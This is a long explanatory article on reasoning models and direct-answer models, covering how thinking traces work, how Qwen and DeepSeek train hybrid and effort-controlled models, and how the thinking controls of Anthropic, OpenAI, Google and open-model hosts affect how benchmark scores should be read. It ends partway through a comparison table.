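# Reasoning models and direct-answer models: what the distinction means and how it affects evaluation

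## What is a reasoning model, and can it also be multimodal?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate work, usually called a trace or chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. A direct-answer model begins its reply without this stage. A multimodal model takes in more than text, most often images. "Reasoning" is a technical label here. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, the machine-learning writer Raschka warns against reading it literally, because it means that the model writes intermediate text that works through the question step by step and implies nothing about whether the model reasons as people do.

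Developers publish test scores for both reasoning models and direct-answer models, and many current systems can run in either mode. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows which mode the system was using during the test, and understanding the difference requires knowing what a reasoning trace does.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often only parts of words. To produce a reply, it uses all the text so far, including the user's question, to calculate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the calculation again. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

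Each pass through the loop uses the same fixed stack of layers, which limits how much the model can work out between one token and the next. Only the text and what the model can compute from it carry over to the next pass. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) explains this in terms of computing theory. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, turns a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs, but it lacks the rewritable memory that a general-purpose computer needs. The model makes up for this by writing partial results as intermediate tokens, which become part of the input on the next pass. The number of tokens needed depends on how many steps the task has. The argument concerns an idealised model that solves a single task, and the paper distinguishes these intermediate tokens from the trace of a full-size system.

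Experiments on a small real model support the same conclusion. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to multiply multi-digit numbers. One version wrote only the answer, and the other wrote out the steps of long multiplication first. The version without steps struggled to multiply two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones, while the version with steps was almost always right. Removing every word from the steps, leaving only numbers and symbols, made little difference to the results, so the benefit did not come from the readable prose.

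They then altered some of the steps. In one case they changed a carried 2 to a 4 while the model was working out 8493 × 7, and it went on to write 59471 instead of the correct 59451. The altered carry should cause exactly this error, so the model was using the written digit. When multiplying by 1, however, the model tended to copy the other number and ignore the altered carry. The experiment shows that a small model can use the steps in its trace to do arithmetic, but it does not show whether a large commercial model uses every token in its trace this way.

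### One question, answered both ways

Take a bar chart of a firm's sales, 340 units in 2024 and 391 in 2025, and the question by what percentage sales grew.

If the model answers directly with just "15%", the first token it writes is already part of the answer. It therefore has to read both bars, subtract and divide without first writing down intermediate values such as the 340.

With a trace, the model first writes that the 2024 bar is at 340, then that the 2025 bar is at 391, that the difference is 51, and that 51 divided by 340 is 0.15. Each step is easy and has the earlier results as input. The model writes "15%" for the user only after these steps, and the user may see the same reply as when the model answers directly. In symbols, a direct answer *y* to a question *x* comes from the probability distribution P(*y* | *x*). With a trace *z*, the model first produces *z* from P(*z* | *x*)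 and then the answer from P(*y* | *x*, *z*).

A trace also lets the model go back and revise earlier steps. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, bases its case for thinking largely on the point that a model answering in a single pass has no scratch work, no checking and no chance to change its approach halfway. But errors in a trace can carry forward. If the model misreads 391 as 381 and doesn't catch the mistake, it gets a difference of 41 and an answer of about 12%, even if it does the division correctly.

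### From a prompting trick to a standard feature

The idea of having a model work through intermediate steps is older than the models trained to do it. In 2022, Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which gets an ordinary model to include its steps in the reply. That May, another paper, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, introduced the instruction to think step by step. OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024, having used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make the model produce its own chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) placed it in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions. The programmer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, saw o1 as a specialised extension of the step-by-step prompting trick. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January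 2025 and published how it was trained. By mid-2026, Raschka called reasoning models a standard part of new releases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, then a week old, came in three sizes, each with five or six settings for how much reasoning the model does.

### Images go in, traces come out

A reasoning model can also be multimodal, because reasoning depends on what the model writes before it answers, while reading images depends on what inputs it can take. Qwen3-VL, a family of models from Alibaba's Qwen team, shows how this works. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), one network turns the image into numerical features, a second, much smaller network compresses each two-by-two block of features into a single visual token, and the language model receives these visual tokens along with the text. The model then generates its output token by token, as it does with text alone, and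 the image doesn't determine whether the next token belongs to a reasoning trace or to an answer.

Qwen has released a model for every combination. All four models in the table have 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for any one token. The figures are percentage scores on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students, with the questions given as text.

| | Direct answer | Thinking |
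|---|---|---|
| **Text only** | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507: 70.3 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507: 92.3 |
| **Text and images** | Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Instruct: 74.7 | Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking: 89.7 |

Qwen states on the model pages for the text-only pair that one model supports only non-thinking mode and the other only thinking mode. For the model in the bottom right-hand corner, *qwen3-vl-235b-a22b-thinking*, Alibaba Cloud lists text, images and video as inputs and text as the only output.

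AIME serves here as a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring method for comparing models. Accuracy is the share of questions with a correct final answer; the working is not scored. Models pick tokens partly by chance, so the same model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Evaluators therefore often report pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. They run each question *n* times, divide the number of correct attempts *c* by *n*, and average over the questions. Pass@10 credits a question if any of ten attempts succeeds, so it can never be lower than pass@1 for the same model. The figures in the table must be averages over several runs, because AIME 2025 has 30 questions and a single run can score 73.3 or 76.7 but not 74.7.

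A model can be both a reasoning model and multimodal, since these are separate properties, but people often treat them as alternatives. The confusion probably dates from the first reasoning models, because o1-preview and R1 took only text when they came out, while GPT-4o, a well-known direct-answer model of the time, read images. Product names may also have contributed. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, an older guide, divides the company's range into "reasoning models" such as o3 and "GPT models" such as GPT-4.1, although both of those models accept images.

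This confusion can lead people to misread scores. In the table, the text-only thinking model scores 17.6 points higher than the image-reading direct-answer model, and thinking accounts for most or all of that gap. The thinking version scores 22.0 points higher than the direct-answer version among the text-only models, and 15.0 points higher among the image-reading ones. Someone who saw only the 17.6-point gap might wrongly conclude that learning to read images had made the model worse at mathematics. In fact, the image-reading model scores only 2.6 points lower than the text-only one among the thinking models, and 4.4 points higher among the direct-answer models. The gains from thinking don't measure its effect alone, however, because the thinking and direct-answer versions were trained differently. On this test, Qwen also let its image-reading thinking model write up to 81,920 tokens, against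 32,768 for the direct-answer version.

Models that both read images and think are now common. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tested seven models that read images, and all but Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct had a thinking mode. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists text and images as inputs and five levels of thinking effort, from low to max. Some models belong in both columns of the table. For example, OpenAI markets GPT-6.1 Terra for work such as comparing technical drawings, and its effort setting includes "none".

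### Thinking in several rounds

A trace can come in several pieces. A model with access to tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, can write some thinking, call a tool, take in the result as new input, and think again before it answers. On a longer task, this cycle can repeat many times. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model thinks, calls a weather tool, gets back "20°C, sunny", and writes its answer. Anthropic counts the whole sequence as one turn of the conversation, although the developer's program has to contact the model twice.

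For the chart question, the tool might crop and enlarge part of the picture. Qwen trained Qwen3-VL on a pattern of this kind, in which the model thinks, acts, analyses the feedback and then answers. The model receives the enlarged bar as new visual tokens, so if it misread 391 as 381, it has a chance to correct the number before it divides.

In such a sequence, the model retains its earlier thinking only as long as the software keeps sending it back. Anthropic requires developers to return that thinking unchanged along with the tool's result, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide strongly recommends the same. When the user asks something new, Anthropic's recent models keep the thinking from earlier turns by default, whereas OpenAI's illustration of a conversation shows the thinking tokens being dropped after each step.

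How much a model thinks also varies from request to request. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a model typically does most of its thinking in the first request after a new user message, and may do none in later requests that only process a tool's result, even at the highest effort levels. A simple factual question may also produce no thinking trace. The setting alone does not guarantee thinking, so anyone who wants to know whether a particular answer came with it has to check that answer.

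### The trace, the summary and the answer

The raw trace is the string of thinking tokens the model actually wrote. Users can read it in full if the model's weights are available to download, as with DeepSeek-R1 or the Qwen models. The trace normally sits between two markers. Raschka stresses that these markers let software separate the trace from the answer and hide it if needed, but add nothing to the model's ability.

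Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the raw traces of their commercial models. Anthropic offers a summary written by a different model, and on its recent models developers must request it. OpenAI and Google also make summaries optional. Google's *Gemini thinking* adds that a summary may be missing because the request was simple and the model did too little thinking to summarise. Anyone studying the displayed "thinking" of a Claude model is therefore reading another model's paraphrase. The final answer is separate from both the trace and the summary, and it is normally the only text that a benchmark grades.

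The customer pays for the raw trace, whether or not it is visible. In an example usage record from Anthropic, a 25-token question leads to 348 output tokens, of which 312 are thinking tokens. That leaves about 36 for the answer, a sentence or two. Anthropic bills all 348 as output. If the display of thinking is off, the customer sees only the answer, roughly a tenth of the billed output. If it is on, the customer also sees a summary of the thinking, which may differ in length from the 312 tokens and adds no charge.

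OpenAI gives a similar example, in which 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are thinking tokens. Both records are illustrations, and real traces vary widely. OpenAI gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Google counts tokens differently. Its sample record has 62 input tokens, 171 output tokens and 297 "thought" tokens, which add up to the stated total of 530, so the output count excludes the trace. To compare that response's length with one from Anthropic or OpenAI, one has to add Google's output and thought tokens, which gives 468.

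## How does one model learn both to think at length and to answer directly?

A hybrid model has one set of weights for both ways of answering, and a setting in the request selects between them. Developers usually build one by first teaching a model to think at length, then adding the direct mode. The best-documented examples come from the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek, which publish their training methods in some detail, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about theirs.

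### From a base model to long worked solutions

Training starts from a base model, a network that has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the base models of the Qwen3 family, released in April 2025, were trained on about 36 trillion tokens, including a stage of about 5 trillion with a larger share of science, mathematics, code and reasoning text. A base model can continue a worked solution in its input, but it does not reliably work through a problem before answering a user.

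The model learns that habit through fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce example replies token by token. At this stage the examples are long worked solutions. The Qwen team collected questions in mathematics, code, logic and science, each with a verified answer or a set of tests for checking code. They used an older Qwen model to filter out questions whose answers were hard to verify and questions it could already answer correctly without working. They then used QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model, to generate several solutions to each remaining question, and discarded solutions that were wrong, repetitive or evidently guessed, or whose thinking did not match the final summary. The team kept this stage as short as possible because it was meant to establish the basic pattern and leave the main improvement to the next stage.

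DeepSeek trained its experimental model R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without fine-tuning it first. R1-Zero became good at reasoning, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its output was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational thinking.

### Learning from answers a program can check

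In reinforcement learning, the model writes attempts and a program checks whether each one ends in the right answer. Raschka describes the simplest reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A symbolic mathematics program can compare a formula with the reference answer, and a compiler or a set of tests can check code. DeepSeek also rewarded R1-Zero for putting its thinking and its answer in the right format. It tried grading the intermediate steps, found that this did not help, and dropped it. The model still learned to backtrack and correct itself, presumably because attempts that did so ended in the right answer more often.

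Both companies turn these rewards into training signals with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets two right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The training step makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and the tokens of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantages. Every token in an attempt, including those in the trace, has that attempt's advantage.

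If only one attempt in eight is right, its advantage rises to about +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. This explains two of Qwen's criteria for choosing questions, which had to be as hard as possible but still learnable for the model. Only 3,995 questions passed. Training on them for 170 steps raised the score of Qwen's largest model from 70.1 to 85.1 on AIME 2024, an earlier edition of the mathematics competition mentioned above.

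Mathematics and code became central to this kind of training because their answers can be checked reliably and easily at scale. *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, an essay by a member of the Qwen team at the time, adds that rewards based on these checks push a model towards correct answers, whereas rewards based on general human preferences can favour an answer for being plausible.

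### Adding the direct mode

At this point the Qwen model had only a thinking mode. To add a second one, the developers needed a signal to indicate which mode to use. They put it in the chat template, the fixed pattern into which software fits a conversation before the model reads it. The template uses control tokens, which users normally never see, to mark where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. It also includes the two markers around a trace.

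Qwen3's template offers two ways to switch thinking off. A user can type a short flag into the message, and the model, trained on many examples with that flag, writes an empty thinking block and then the answer. A developer can instead change a setting so that the software writes the empty block itself. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) shows the resulting text, in which the model's turn already contains an opening marker, blank space and a closing marker before the model generates its first token. The model therefore continues from text in which the thinking has already ended. DeepSeek's V4 models use a slightly different signal, in which a direct reply follows a closing marker.

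An empty thinking block is of limited use unless the model has learned what to do after it. Qwen taught this in a stage it calls thinking mode fusion, which fine-tuned the model further on a mixture of thinking and direct examples. For the thinking examples, the team had the model solve its earlier training questions again and kept the good solutions, so that the new training would not damage existing abilities. The direct examples covered a wider range of tasks, including translation, creative writing, role-play, following instructions, code and mathematics. Thinking was the default, so some thinking examples carried no flag. In longer conversations, the team inserted several flags at random, and the model had to obey the most recent one.

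A final round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task, including following the flags. On Qwen's own test of switching modes mid-conversation, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 88.7 after fusion and 98.9 after this round. Following the flags only means using the right format, though, and reasoning can still appear in the visible answer, depending partly on the mix of training data.

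Qwen also measured what the two later stages did to the thinking mode of the same model:

| Test | Thinking, before fusion | Thinking, after fusion | Thinking, final model | Direct, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
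| LengthCtrl (writing to a set length) | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 87.3 |

Thinking mode became slightly worse at hard mathematics and programming but clearly better at following instructions. The Qwen team suspects that training on more general tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and says it accepted this loss to make the model more versatile. The loss in mathematics is small, since 2.4 points on a 30-question competition is less than one question. The figures also don't isolate the effect of adding a direct mode, because the later stages added new kinds of task as well.

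Qwen's smaller models skipped most of this and learned both modes from the family's largest dense model, Qwen3-32B, and its largest sparse model, Qwen3-235B-A22B. A small model first trained on replies that a large one had written in each mode. In the next step, called on-policy distillation, it wrote its own replies in one mode or the other and adjusted its probability for each next token towards the large model's. In a comparison on the 8-billion-parameter model, on-policy distillation raised the AIME 2024 score from 55.0 to 74.4 using 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 67.6 and took 17,920 hours.

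### Budgets cut a trace short, effort levels shape it

A thinking budget can work without special training. In Qwen3, when the number of thinking tokens reaches the limit, the software stops the model, inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model must answer now, and closes the thinking block. The model then answers from its reasoning so far. Qwen never trained the model on half-finished traces and attributes the model's ability to answer from them to fusion, which had taught it to answer both with a full trace and with none.

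Some models need such a limit. In tests for the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B sometimes kept thinking indefinitely and never reached an answer. The testers set a limit of 32,000 tokens, which they call generous but arbitrary. They suspect that the smallest models had too little reinforcement learning on their own output, since larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably.

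Setting a model's thinking budget to zero can differ from turning thinking off. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested models on images and video by letting them think for up to 2,048 tokens, cutting the trace at various points and reading off the answer. With the Qwen3.5 models, cutting it at zero produced exactly the prompt for thinking off. With Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, the prompt still contained a line or flag to turn thinking on, followed by an empty trace. These models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate with that prompt than with thinking off, probably because their training had rarely or never combined those two signals.

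Effort levels work differently, because the model has to learn to write shorter or longer traces. A single line of text can set the level. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, as *What is reasoning* explains, the system prompt (the instructions that precede the conversation) states that reasoning is low, and the model has been trained to respond to that line with a shorter trace.

DeepSeek has published two ways to train one model to do both. For one, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained separate specialist models for different amounts of thinking, with different length penalties and limits on how much text they could handle. It then used on-policy distillation to combine these and other specialists, more than ten in all, into one model. That model has a direct mode and two thinking modes, High and Max. In Max mode, the model is also instructed to be exhaustive and take no shortcuts.

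*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) replaced the fixed modes with a number from 1 to 100 in the system prompt. During reinforcement learning, the model tries each question at several effort levels *b*, and each attempt loses some reward for the length of its trace:

penalty = min{*C*, *k*(*b*) × trace length / reference length}, where *k*(*b*) = *k*₀ exp(−(*b* − *b*min)/τ).

Here *C* is a cap on the penalty, *b*min is the lowest effort level used in training, *k*₀ is the weight on length at that level, and τ sets how quickly the weight falls as effort rises. As an invented example, let *b*min and τ both be 25, *k*₀ be 0.4 and the reference length be 10,000 tokens, and suppose two correct attempts use 2,000 and 8,000 thinking tokens. At effort 25 they lose 0.08 and 0.32, so the shorter one scores clearly higher. At effort 100 the weight is about twenty times lower and they lose roughly 0.004 and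 0.016, so being brief makes little difference to the score.

DeepSeek compares attempts only with others at the same effort level. Otherwise, high-effort attempts would tend to score higher just because their penalties were smaller. The model learns from a limited set of levels, but values in between also work after training. The public service offers three settings, "low" (50), "high" (75) and "max" (100), so even "low" is in the middle of the scale.

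The name of an effort level alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will reason. For example, Together AI, a company that hosts open models, accepts "low" and "medium" effort settings for one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro but runs both as "high".

### When the model chooses for itself

Qwen3 thinks by default unless a person turns thinking off, and it does not learn when thinking is worthwhile. A model can learn to choose if its training rewards correct answers and penalises token use. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the model loses 0.1 for every 1,000 thinking tokens. On an easy question that the model always gets right, a direct answer earns 1.0 and an answer after 2,000 thinking tokens earns 0.8, so training favours the direct answer. On a hard question, the model might be right 10 per cent of the time without thinking and 80 per cent of the time with 2,000 thinking tokens.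 The average rewards are then 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours thinking.

For this to work, the model has to produce both long traces and direct answers during GRPO. If all eight attempts at an easy question begin with a long trace, GRPO has no direct answer to reinforce. Training on both modes beforehand helps, because the model will then occasionally produce an empty or very short trace on its own. Too high a penalty on tokens would train the model to stop reasoning on hard questions before solving them.

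*e1* (2025) adjusts the length limit to each question. Its prompts ask the model to use a certain percentage of effort, and a correct attempt earns reward only if it is no longer than that percentage of the average length needed to solve the question. At 50 per cent, the limit is 2,000 tokens for a question that normally takes 4,000, and 300 for one that normally takes 600. The trained model used a smaller share of its tokens on easy problems than the model it started from, although nobody had labelled the problems by difficulty. Commercial models now behave similarly. Anthropic's models, for example, may skip the trace on a simple question even when thinking is on, but Anthropic has not published the training behind this behaviour.

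### One hybrid or two siblings?

The alternative to a hybrid is to train two models from the same base, one to think at length and one to answer directly. Qwen switched to this approach in July 2025, three months after releasing Qwen3, with separate Instruct and Thinking models that included the text-only pair in the table above. Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called the split a reversal of Qwen's approach in April.

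ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning* quotes a post in which Alibaba Cloud said that, after talking to the community, it would train the two kinds of model separately to make each as good as possible. The team member's essay explains more fully that good direct answers are short, inexpensive and strict about format, while good thinking uses tokens to explore alternatives, and that training data for one can make the other worse. If the data are mixed carelessly, the thinking rambles and the direct answers become less reliable and more expensive. The team member acknowledges that the team did not get everything right in balancing the two. The essay also gives a commercial reason: many customers wanted a fast, inexpensive model for bulk work such as labelling and rewriting, and had no use for a thinking mode.

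The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Qwen's largest hybrid scored 81.5 on AIME 2025 with thinking on, and the separate Thinking model of the same size scored 92.3. But the Thinking model also had three more months of work on data and training, and the fusion stage had lowered the smaller Qwen3-32B's mathematics scores by only about two points. Separating the modes may have helped mainly by letting each team improve its own data without worrying about the other mode.

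DeepSeek moved in the opposite direction. It had offered V3 for direct answers and R1 for reasoning, both built on the same base model. In August 2025 it replaced them with V3.1, which it announced as one model with two modes. Developers could keep using the same two model names in their programs, but "deepseek-chat" now meant V3.1 with thinking off and "deepseek-reasoner" meant V3.1 with thinking on, so anyone comparing the two was now comparing settings of one model. On the model page, DeepSeek reported that V3.1's answers were about as good as the latest R1's, and faster. Anthropic had argued for the same approach earlier that year with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, saying that reasoning should be part of a model and not a separate product.

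In 2026 both Chinese companies build hybrids. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash thinks by default, and according to T-Systems, a hosting company, an effort setting of "none" turns this off. Qwen says that Qwen3.8-27B also thinks unless a request disables it, and that effort can be set to low, medium or "xhigh", the default. But for the largest model in that family, a comment in the sample code reproduced on Interfaze's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B* page warns that thinking "should not be turned off". Sibling models also still exist. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) lists Ministral 3, from the French company Mistral, as separate Instruct and Reasoning models.

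A hybrid is cheaper to run than two sibling models for anyone who needs both modes, and it can switch modes between messages. It also makes comparisons between the modes cleaner, because both sets of answers come from the same weights. But developers train the direct mode with its own examples, so its score reflects how well that training went as well as how the thinking model performs without its trace.

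### What changes when the model reads images

A multimodal model is trained in much the same order. The visual tokens are in the user's message next to the question, so the switch for thinking can stay at the start of the model's reply.

The encoder, the network that first processes the image, does most of its learning before the model learns to think. DeepSeek first trained the encoder of V4.1-Flash on small images, then attached it to a small language model and trained it further on captions, charts and images of text. It then discarded that language model and kept the encoder unchanged for most of the main model's pretraining. The system scales larger images down to fit within 1,344 by 1,344 pixels. If this makes a chart label illegible, a longer trace cannot recover it, although a model with a cropping tool could go back to the original image.

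Reinforcement learning then needs image questions with answers that a program can check. The answer can be a number, such as a length in a geometry diagram, a count of objects or a value read from a chart. It can also be a letter in a multiple-choice test or the text on a scanned page. When the task is to locate an object, the program can measure how much the model's box overlaps with the correct one. A request to describe a photograph has no single right answer, so a person or another model has to judge the reply, which is less reliable.

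In principle, this leaves many tasks besides mathematics. The survey *From Perception to Reasoning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists reinforcement learning methods for medical images, visual perception and recognising emotions in video. Mathematics still has practical advantages. Its answers are exact, and its problems take several steps, so the same model will often succeed on some attempts and fail on others. GRPO depends on that variation. A capable model asked what colour a car is will probably be right eight times out of eight and learn nothing. The language model has also usually been trained on text mathematics already, and it can use the same skills on a geometry problem with a diagram.

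This kind of training is a poor way to teach a model to look carefully, because every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. Suppose that two of eight attempts at the chart from the first section, with sales of 340 and 391, give the correct answer of 15 per cent. Of the six wrong attempts, three misread a bar and three read both bars correctly but made a mistake in the division. All six receive an advantage of −0.58, so the training penalises the tokens with the correct chart reading in the last three as much as those with the misreading in the first three.

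## Who decides which models count as reasoning models, and by what test?

Developers, hosting companies and testers all call certain models reasoning models, but they have no agreed definition. Together AI defines a reasoning model as one trained to think step by step before it answers. OpenAI defines it by behavior, as one that uses internal reasoning tokens before it responds. Both definitions fit early reasoning models such as o1-preview, whose reasoning could not be turned off. Many current models can respond without using reasoning tokens, so whether they count as reasoning models depends on the definition and sometimes on the individual request.

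### Training, interface and behaviour

One test classifies a model by how its developer trained it. A model trained to write a trace before answering counts as a reasoning model, whatever setting someone later runs it in. This test is convenient for sorting models into lists because the result doesn't change from one request to the next. But when a developer reveals little about its methods, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, outsiders have to infer the training from the product.

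Another test is whether the interface offers a trace separate from the answer, a switch for thinking, or a choice of effort levels. Together AI sorts its models this way. Its "reasoning only" models always produce a trace, "hybrid" models have a switch, and "adjustable effort" models accept an effort level. A model can belong to more than one type, as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash does. Anyone can apply this test by reading the documentation, but the result depends on how a company has packaged the model. Together AI returns most traces in their own field, but DeepSeek-R1's trace arrives in the same field as the answer, between two markers, so requiring a separate field would exclude one of the best-known reasoning models. Together AI also recommends Qwen3.5 9B as a non-reasoning model for fast, simple work, although other models in the Qwen3.5 family have a thinking mode.

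The most literal test is whether the model wrote a trace for a given request, so the same model can pass on one request and fail on the next. An empty thinking block can mean either a long trace or none, and only the count of thinking tokens shows which. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, newer Claude models by default return a thinking block with no text, even when the model has thought at length. Doubleword's *Reasoning effort*, a guide from a hosting company, warns that Qwen3 may return an empty block when thinking is off, to stay compatible with other software.

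The tests can give different results for the same model, as they do for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, describes effort as a setting for reasoning models and lists four values for GPT-5.1: none, low, medium and high. The default is "none", which turns reasoning off. GPT-5.1 passes the training test, since OpenAI must have trained it to reason at the other three levels, and it passes the interface test because it has an effort setting. But it fails the behaviour test when a developer doesn't choose a level, because it then answers directly. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are similar, because thinking is off on both until a request turns it on.

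### Anthropic: from optional to always on

Anthropic's controls have changed with almost every generation. On the Claude 4.5 models, thinking is off until a developer turns it on and sets a budget of at least 1,024 tokens. From Claude 4.7 onwards, the models no longer accept a budget and instead use what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, in which the model determines whether and how much to think on each request, guided by the effort level. Adaptive thinking is off by default on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and on by default on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

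Thinking cannot be turned off on the strongest recent models. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* lists thinking as always on, at every effort level, for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. A program that tries to disable it on one of these models gets an error instead of an answer.

Developers who use Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 through the API, the interface that connects other companies' programs to the models, can turn thinking off only at the low, medium and high effort levels. Anthropic rejects requests that turn it off at "xhigh" or "max", presumably because those levels are meant for the most thorough work. In Anthropic's own Claude app, nobody can turn thinking off on either model, so the interface test gives a different result in the app than in the API.

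Sonnet 5.5 has an intermediate setting called "between_tools". It replaces the ordinary off switch and also works only up to high effort. The model begins its reply or its first tool call without thinking. In the weather example from the first section, it would call the weather tool at once and could write something after receiving the result and before answering. Anthropic's guide for app users describes this as thinking that happens only between tool calls, while its developer documentation describes it as short updates that come back labelled as thinking blocks. One of Anthropic's error messages also refers to thinking as "disabled" in this setting. A tester who counted thinking blocks could therefore find some in a run that Anthropic's software treats as having thinking off. On a question that involves no tools, the setting should produce a direct answer.

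"Always on" means that a request cannot remove the model's option to think, but the model can still skip the trace on a simple question. According to Anthropic, this can happen even at medium effort, the default for Opus 5.5. Asking for a direct answer without deliberation makes a trace less likely on most models, though Anthropic warns that this doesn't work reliably on Haiku 5.5. Models also tend to think less per request as a conversation gets longer. If a developer forces the model to call a tool, the response starts with the tool call and contains no thinking block.

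Under the older system of fixed budgets, Claude thinks on every request, though it may stop well before reaching the budget, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*. So once a developer turns on Opus 4.5's optional thinking, the model thinks every time, whereas the "always on" Opus 5.5 may not.

### Google and OpenAI

Google's Gemini 2.5 models take a thinking budget in tokens. On 2.5 Flash, the budget ranges from 0 to 24,576, where 0 turns thinking off, and a setting of −1 lets the model adjust the amount to the question. On 2.5 Pro, the range is 128 to 32,768, so users can't turn thinking off. Google says any of these models may use more or fewer tokens than the budget specifies.

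With Gemini 3, Google replaced the numeric thinking setting with named levels: minimal, low, medium and high. "Minimal" comes closest to turning thinking off. Google says that it matches the "no thinking" setting for most queries, but that the model may still reason very briefly on complex tasks. A run at "minimal" on a benchmark of easy and hard questions could therefore contain direct answers to the easy ones and short reasoning traces on some of the hard ones.

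Gemini 3.1 Pro has no "minimal" level, and Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash return an error if a request asks for it. Gemini 4 Argon also lacks it. Google's October 2026 table lists its levels as low, medium and high, with medium as the default. Within the Flash line, the lowest available setting has risen from fully off in 2.5 to "minimal" in 3.6 and "low" in 3.8.

The result of the interface test also depends on which API is checked. That table is for a second Google API, called Interactions, and lists the levels low, medium and high for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no off setting, but the same model does have an off setting in the API that uses budgets.

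OpenAI uses effort levels throughout: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Each model accepts some of them. OpenAI recommends "none" for tasks such as voice applications, fast information retrieval and classification, where speed matters and reasoning adds little. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject it. Because the Sol models differ, a tester cannot tell from the product name alone whether thinking can be turned off. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models also have a "pro" mode, which does more work for each answer. It is independent of the effort level, so a GPT-6 model can run in pro mode at medium effort.

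All three companies have stopped letting users turn off thinking in their most capable general models, though they still allow it in some smaller or older ones. As a result, outsiders can no longer measure how Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra performs with thinking off.

### Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi

Open-weight models involve another party, the host, because several companies can offer the same model, each with its own controls. For Qwen3 deployments that do not list "none" as an effort level, Doubleword recommends typing Qwen's own no-thinking flag, described in the previous section, into the message. The model was trained to respond to that flag, even though the host's menu doesn't show the option.

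A host can also list more effort settings than the model's developer offers, so a listed value shows only that the host's software accepts it. DeepSeek's public service offers three effort settings for V4.1-Flash, but T-Systems' *Reasoning* lists eight accepted values for the same model, from "none" to "max", including "ultra". It also lists "none" for Claude Opus 5.5, although Anthropic does not allow thinking to be turned off on that model. T-Systems' software presumably converts that value to something else or ignores it.

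Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, always reasons, according to *Concepts & capability filters* from the model directory LLMReference. It has at least one lower effort level, since testers have published results for "Kimi K3 (low)". Together AI returns the model's reasoning trace in a separate field.

The table gives the controls available to developers in autumn 2026, up to 5 December.

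| Developer | Model | Default | Control | Can thinking be off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 | On | Effort level | No |
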